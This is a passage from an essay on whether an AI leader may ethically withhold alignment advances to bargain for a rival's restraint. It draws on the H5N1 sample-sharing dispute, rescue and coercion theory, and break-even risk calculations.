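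Indonesia carried out its threat even though it was highly exposed to H5N1. Its officials may have felt they had little to lose, since better surveillance leads to better vaccines and they didn't expect to get enough vaccine. An AI leader would have more to lose by withholding, because sharing could make it safer even if it received nothing in return.

Indonesia also asked for something that was fairly easy to give. Drug companies could promise a tenth of their vaccine, sell the rest, and keep their access to the virus. A compute cap would be a much larger sacrifice for China, which sees AI as a source of economic and military power. The flu dispute is therefore better evidence that withholding can win a share of the benefits than that it can make a rival restrain itself.

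The 2011 framework settles the terms of exchange before an emergency, so countries don't have to negotiate over each sample during an outbreak. AI laboratories could similarly agree in advance that any laboratory receiving reports of another's accidents must share the fixes it develops from them. Such a rule would be harder to enforce because an engineer could use an idea from an accident report without leaving a trace, whereas the WHO's network knows which companies it has given samples to.

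## Whether withholding as leverage is ethically defensible

A leader that withholds an alignment advance to win restraint from a rival leaves people in danger whom it could have helped to protect. The case against doing this rests on three premises:

- Anyone who can help prevent a catastrophe at modest cost has a strong duty to do so.
- Sharing an alignment advance would help prevent one.
- Withholding it endangers people who never refused the leader's terms.

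If all three are true, withholding the advance as leverage is wrong. They are probably true of many safety tests and simple fixes, which a leader could share without giving up much. The argument is weaker when the rival is likely to accept a conditional offer and that offer would protect the same people better than a gift.

### The duty to prevent a catastrophe

The best-known defence of such a duty is Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. He argues that people in rich countries have the same duty to famine victims thousands of miles away.

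Singer gives two versions of the principle. In the strong one, which he prefers, people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. In the moderate one, they ought to prevent only very bad things, and only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a similar Rescue Principle in 1998. It requires people to prevent something very bad if they can do so with only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Scanlon also counts what they have given up in earlier rescues, so a leader that had already sacrificed a lot by sharing many techniques might be allowed to keep the next one.

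Philosophers disagree about how much people must sacrifice for distant strangers. Davis (2023) describes a moderate answer and a demanding one, on which affluent people must give far more than they do, even if this makes their own lives worse. The disagreement hardly matters when the leader is deciding whether to share a test for deception with little capability spillover, because the leader would lose so little by sharing it.

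The objection matters much more for a technique that would make a rival's most powerful systems reliable. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead in AI, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. Someone with that fear could see helping China align a superintelligence as a sacrifice comparable to the catastrophe the help would prevent. Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. The objection therefore gives a government a reason to hesitate before sharing a full solution to alignment, but it does not justify withholding a warning about a dangerous fault.

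A government might also defend withholding by saying that it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Singer rejects this kind of partiality. But even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have reason to share alignment advances, since a global catastrophe would kill them too.

### Whether a gift would help

Singer later defended some conditions on aid. In a postscript to his essay, he wrote that there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow their population growth, because famine would only return. He denied that this would be coercive, arguing that nobody has a duty to give aid that won't work and that countries are free to refuse it.

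The same reasoning applies to some alignment advances. If a partial fix would lead a rival to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back, the leader has no duty to hand over the fix without a promise of restraint. But if the technique would make the rival safer even without restraint, Singer's defence no longer applies. A leader that demands major concessions for a technique because it would prevent accidents can't easily claim that giving it away would do no good.

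Singer also considered people who refuse to give to charity because they want governments to take over. They would need a "definite probability" that their refusal would bring about large-scale government aid. Otherwise, they let people suffer and achieve nothing by it. A leader that withholds a safety technique to secure a compute cap likewise needs evidence that withholding it will probably work, even if the cap would be valuable.

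### People who refused nothing

If the Chinese government turned down an American offer, people in Kenya or Brazil would face the same danger as people in China, despite having no part in the refusal. They might also lose the technique's protection against other developers' mistakes, because the leader can't publish the technique and still keep it from China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The leader could give the technique to some of these developers in confidence, but each new recipient would make a leak more likely.

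Withholding a fix as leverage isn't innocent, even if only the rival endangers people by building the dangerous system. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which may make withholding less serious than building the system. But the leader deliberately leaves the danger in place because it gives the rival a reason to make concessions, and that goes beyond the neglect of a passer-by who ignores a drowning child.

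A better reply is that withholding may make bystanders safer on average by lowering the overall chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. People in Kenya would then have reason to support the policy, but nobody has asked them, and they would have to trust the leader's estimate of the policy's chances of success.

This reply doesn't work when a technique protects a smaller group, such as patients who use Chinese medical chatbots. If the United States withheld the technique, those patients would bear nearly all of the danger, while most of the benefit of a compute cap would go to other people. Because the United States itself would be in little danger, the techniques it can most credibly threaten to withhold include some that it has the weakest moral case for withholding.

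### Offer or threat

Part of the moral question is whether the leader is making the rival an offer or a threat. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Telling them apart requires a baseline, the situation to which the proposal is compared.

In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave would escape a beating, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so Nozick counts the proposal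 as a threat.

Suppose an American laboratory will give China a test for deception only if China accepts a compute limit. If the laboratory normally publishes such tests, the proposal is a threat because it leaves China worse off than usual. If the laboratory has always kept such tests secret, the proposal looks like an offer, unless the laboratory ought to have shared the test anyway. China would prefer whichever baseline includes the test, so on Nozick's rule the proposal is a threat if China would normally have received the test or was already owed it.

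Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on coercion, judged whether a demand is a threat mainly by what people are owed. In one of his examples, a lifeguard demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer. The swimmer would rather pay than drown, but the demand is a threat because the lifeguard already owes her the rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, on many accounts a rescuer who has a duty to help and threatens to withhold that help unless paid is using coercion.

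A leader in AI might have a duty to share its alignment knowledge even though it has no employment contract like the lifeguard's. The Philosophers' Magazine argues that people who benefit from a practice of rescue owe their fair share of the rescuing. Sailors rescue one another, which makes every sailor safer, including those who have never needed rescuing. AI laboratories similarly benefit from safety research that others have published, so they have some duty to contribute to it.

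The rival has a weaker claim if it created its own danger. The encyclopedia discusses a person who jumps into the sea on purpose and immediately regrets it. A rescuer might be entitled to charge her more than someone who fell in by accident, although many philosophers would still limit the price. People would be more reckless if others always bore the consequences. The comparison with the person who jumped fits a government that chooses to build dangerous AI, but not the people its AI could kill.

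The leader probably owes protection mainly to the people the technique would make safer, and less to the rival's government. It can attach a condition to sharing the technique without breaching that duty if the condition protects them better than sharing it unconditionally would. A condition that only enriches the leader deprives those people of protection they are owed.

Under Wertheimer's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains, a threat is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. China might be able to develop the technique itself, or keep the dangerous system out of use until it did, and either would often be a reasonable choice.

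American chip controls could make it coercive to trade safety advances for Chinese concessions. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island whom an employer offers barely enough to live on. The offer is better than starvation, but Zimmerman considers it coercive if the employer has also stopped the person from building a boat. Some people in the Chinese AI industry say American chip restrictions leave them less computing power for safety tests. If they are right, the United States would be demanding concessions for safety help while making that help harder to do without. The encyclopedia suggests that the coercion would lie in blocking the alternatives rather than in the offer itself, so Washington could weaken this objection by letting Chinese laboratories use American chips for safety tests.

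The greatest danger is that China refuses the terms. The technique would then remain secret, and people everywhere would be less safe than if China had accepted. Asking only about coercion misses this danger, because on Nozick's account coercion happens only if the recipient gives in.

It is also unclear why offering a trade would be wrong if staying silent is allowed. *Exploitation, Social Justice* explains what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, which holds that if one person has a right not to deal with another, a deal that leaves the other no worse off can't be morally worse than no deal. By this reasoning, a leader that offers its technique in return for a compute cap behaves no worse than one that keeps the technique secret forever. But the principle applies only if the leader has a right to keep the technique secret, and the duty of rescue casts doubt on that. The leader that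 offers a trade may behave better than the one that stays silent, while both do less than they should. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes that Wertheimer rejected the principle.

### When a condition beats a gift

The strongest argument for withholding is that it may save more lives. Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining example, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the leader shares nothing, 6% if it shares freely, and 3% if it shares and the rival accepts restraint. If withholding succeeds with probability p, the average chance of catastrophe is

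3p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 7p

Withholding has a lower average risk than the 6% from a gift only if its chance of success, p, is above 4/7, or about 57%. With a 50% chance of success, the average risk is 6.5%, so the leader should give the technique away. With an 80% chance, it is 4.4%, and withholding is safer.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much sharing freely would reduce the risk. If sharing reduced it to 4%, withholding would need about an 86% chance of success to be equally safe. If sharing reduced it only to 8%, withholding would need about a 29% chance. If sharing would increase the danger because of risk compensation, withholding would be safer even if the rival were certain to refuse.

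Nobody knows the probabilities, but few specialists expect the United States and China to agree on such a trade soon. Withholding a useful technique to win a broad compute cap would therefore probably fail this test now. Withholding it to win a narrower concession, such as testing the largest models before release, might pass.

The longer talks take, the more likely they must be to succeed for withholding an advance to be safer than giving it away. Suppose that the danger is spread evenly across 24 months and that talks take six months, after which they either succeed or fail for good. Even if they succeed, the total chance of catastrophe is 4.75%, including 2.5 percentage points from the months of talks. Withholding is then safer only if the talks have more than about a 76% chance of success. If they take longer than about ten months, giving the advance away at the start would have been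 safer even if success was certain.

Some people would object to deciding the question by averages at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes two common complaints about moral views based only on outcomes. The first is that these views demand too much, because people must always do whatever has the best result, however much they have to sacrifice. The second is that they permit too much, because they can require somebody to kill one innocent person to save two others.

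The second complaint still has some force, even though withholding isn't killing. With a 60% chance of success, withholding lowers the average chance of catastrophe only from 6% to 5.8%, and it carries a 40% chance of leaving people with a 10% risk that the leader could have reduced to 6%. If a catastrophe followed, the survivors would take little comfort in knowing that the policy had been slightly better on average. Anyone who thinks that people have a claim to be rescued should therefore want odds of success well above the break-even point.

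Once the rival has refused, withholding leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10%, while sharing would lower it to 6%, so the argument that justified making the threat no longer justifies carrying it out. If the leader carries it out anyway to help win later deals, it exposes people to danger now for the sake of bargains that may never happen, and it should have good evidence that those bargains are likely.

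### Demands that reduce the same danger

The break-even calculation works only if the rival's concession makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the United States demanded lower tariffs on its soybeans in return for a safety technique. The chance of catastrophe would be 6% if China agreed, the same as if the United States had given the technique away, and 10% if China refused. However likely China was to agree, the demand could not be safer than giving the technique away.

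Some theories of coercion object to unrelated demands for a different reason. Kiener describes a blackmailer who threatens to report people's crimes unless they enrol in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but using the threat of a report to get something unrelated puts undue pressure on them. So even if a leader had every right to keep its technique secret, it could still act wrongly by using people's fear of an AI catastrophe to win a trade concession.

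Governments attach unrelated conditions to benefits. American states, for example, have had to pass particular laws to receive highway money. A state that refuses has worse roads, but its refusal doesn't endanger people on other continents. The case for a strict rule against such conditions is much stronger when the benefit is protection from a global catastrophe.

Applied to the usual demands, the test gives these results:

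| Demand | Does it reduce the same danger? |
|---|---|
| Limits on training the most powerful models | Yes, if the limits cover the systems that could cause the catastrophe |
| Inspections | Yes, if they help to enforce a limit or find unsafe systems |
| Reports of accidents and failed tests | Usually, because others can learn from them |
| Lower tariffs or market access | No |
| Giving up a territorial claim | No |

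A compute cap can pass the test and still be partly an attempt to stay ahead, and Beijing would suspect that it is. The leader can show that the cap is mainly for safety by accepting a similar limit itself, or by agreeing to a different measure that reduces the danger equally but harms the rival's economy less. A leader that refuses both is probably seeking an advantage.

Even a relevant demand can be too large. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the rival refuses. A strict cap would lower it to 3% but has only a 50% chance of acceptance, while a milder limit would lower it to 4% and has an 80% chance. The average risk is then 6.5% under the strict demand, which is worse than giving the advance away unconditionally, and 5.2% under the milder one, which is better. The leader therefore has a moral as well as a practical reason to moderate its terms.

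An unrelated concession might prevent a different disaster. If China gave up a territorial claim, for instance, a war might become less likely, and that benefit would matter on a view that counts every outcome. But a government can describe almost any foreign policy goal as a way to prevent war, and it would be judging its own case. Including territory in the bargain would also give China more reason to treat every American warning about AI safety as a bargaining tactic.

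### Whether companies have the same permissions as states

A company usually has no duty to give its inventions to competitors, and it may keep an ordinary product feature secret for profit. It has a weaker claim to withhold a method that could prevent a global catastrophe, because sharing that method would benefit other people far more.

It can't simply leave that duty to its government either. Singer's argument makes no exception for people who can point to others equally able to help. He criticised people who gave nothing because they thought famine relief was the government's responsibility, but who took no political action either. If export law stops a laboratory from giving an unpublished technique to a Chinese engineer, the laboratory can still apply for a licence or publish the technique.

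Bargaining is harder to justify for a company than for a state, because a company can secure less for the public. It can ask a competitor to publish test results, but it can't obtain a national compute cap. Suppose a competitor's published results would lower the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 5.5%, with the other figures unchanged. Withholding would then need about an 89% chance of success to be better than giving the technique away. A company should therefore withhold an important safety technique only if the competitor is almost certain to agree.

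Companies also profit from secrecy, so they may overestimate how much good their terms would do. Governments have selfish motives too, but citizens in a democracy can vote out leaders who risk their safety. People abroad get very little protection from this because they can't vote there, and a state's authority to take risks on behalf of its own citizens doesn't extend to them.

A private company can still have enormous power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion describes Joan McGregor's view that a stronger party can coerce a weaker one simply by taking advantage of its bargaining position. The weaker party must depend on the stronger one, and the stronger one must have influence over whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm. A laboratory with the only reliable fix for a dangerous fault could be in that position, even if it did not cause the fault.

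Some companies may have chosen a stricter duty. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes general duties to help others from duties people choose, such as those of a US Marine, and considers the chosen ones more specific and demanding. A laboratory that raises money and recruits staff by promising to make AI safe for everyone has arguably chosen such a duty. That laboratory would find it harder to justify holding back a safety method than a company that had promised only to make a profit.

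### Rules for limited withholding

A leader could take a middle course by sharing minimum safeguards freely and bargaining over the rest, or by setting a date after which it will release its alignment advances whatever the rival does. Either approach reduces the danger that remains if the rival refuses a deal, but also gives the rival less reason to accept one.

The table compares these rules using the same figures, on the assumption that the rival accepts at once or not at all and that the danger is spread evenly over 24 months. The minimum safeguards alone lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%. The last column shows the most the rival would give up by accepting restraint if it would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

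| Rule | Chance of catastrophe after a refusal | Chance of acceptance needed to beat a gift | Most the rival would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold for good | 10% | 57% | 7 |
| Release after 12 months | 8% | 40% | 5 |
| Release after 6 months | 7% | 25% | 4 |
| Share minimum safeguards, bargain over the rest | 7% | 25% | 4 |
| Share everything now | 6% | None | 3 |

If the leader releases the technique after six months, it needs less than half the chance of acceptance it would otherwise need. But the rival can then wait, so the most it will give up for the technique falls from 7 to 4. Sharing minimum safeguards has the same effect in this example because it leaves the same danger after a refusal. As in the earlier bargaining example, the rival would accept restraint that meant giving up less than 3 even if the leader shared everything.

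A minimum-sharing rule may reduce leverage by less than the table suggests. Most of the safeguards that a leader should share freely, such as tests that expose dangerous behaviour, add so little to a rival's capabilities that the rival would not believe a threat to withhold them, even without the rule. The leader could still bargain with training methods that also make AI much more powerful.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a minimum. A leader could define it so narrowly that it included only things the rival already had. Both sides could instead ask a neutral evaluator to decide, under the rule that any technique that prevents serious accidents and adds little capability is shared without conditions. Bystanders would then get some protection even if the bargaining failed.

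A deadline is simpler to define but harder to keep. When the date arrived, officials who thought the rival was about to give in would be tempted to extend it by three months, perhaps repeatedly. The leader could prevent this by giving the technique to a third party with instructions to publish it on the agreed date. That would also make the threat to wait more believable, as long as the leader couldn't ask for an early release.

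Waiting another four months for a fixed release date might be indefensible if the rival were about to deploy a system that the technique could make safe. The leader could allow early release in an emergency, but the rival might then create an emergency to get the technique without giving anything in return. A neutral evaluator could decide whether the danger was real. If it was, the leader should release the technique even if the rival had caused the emergency on purpose, because the people in danger had no part in that decision.
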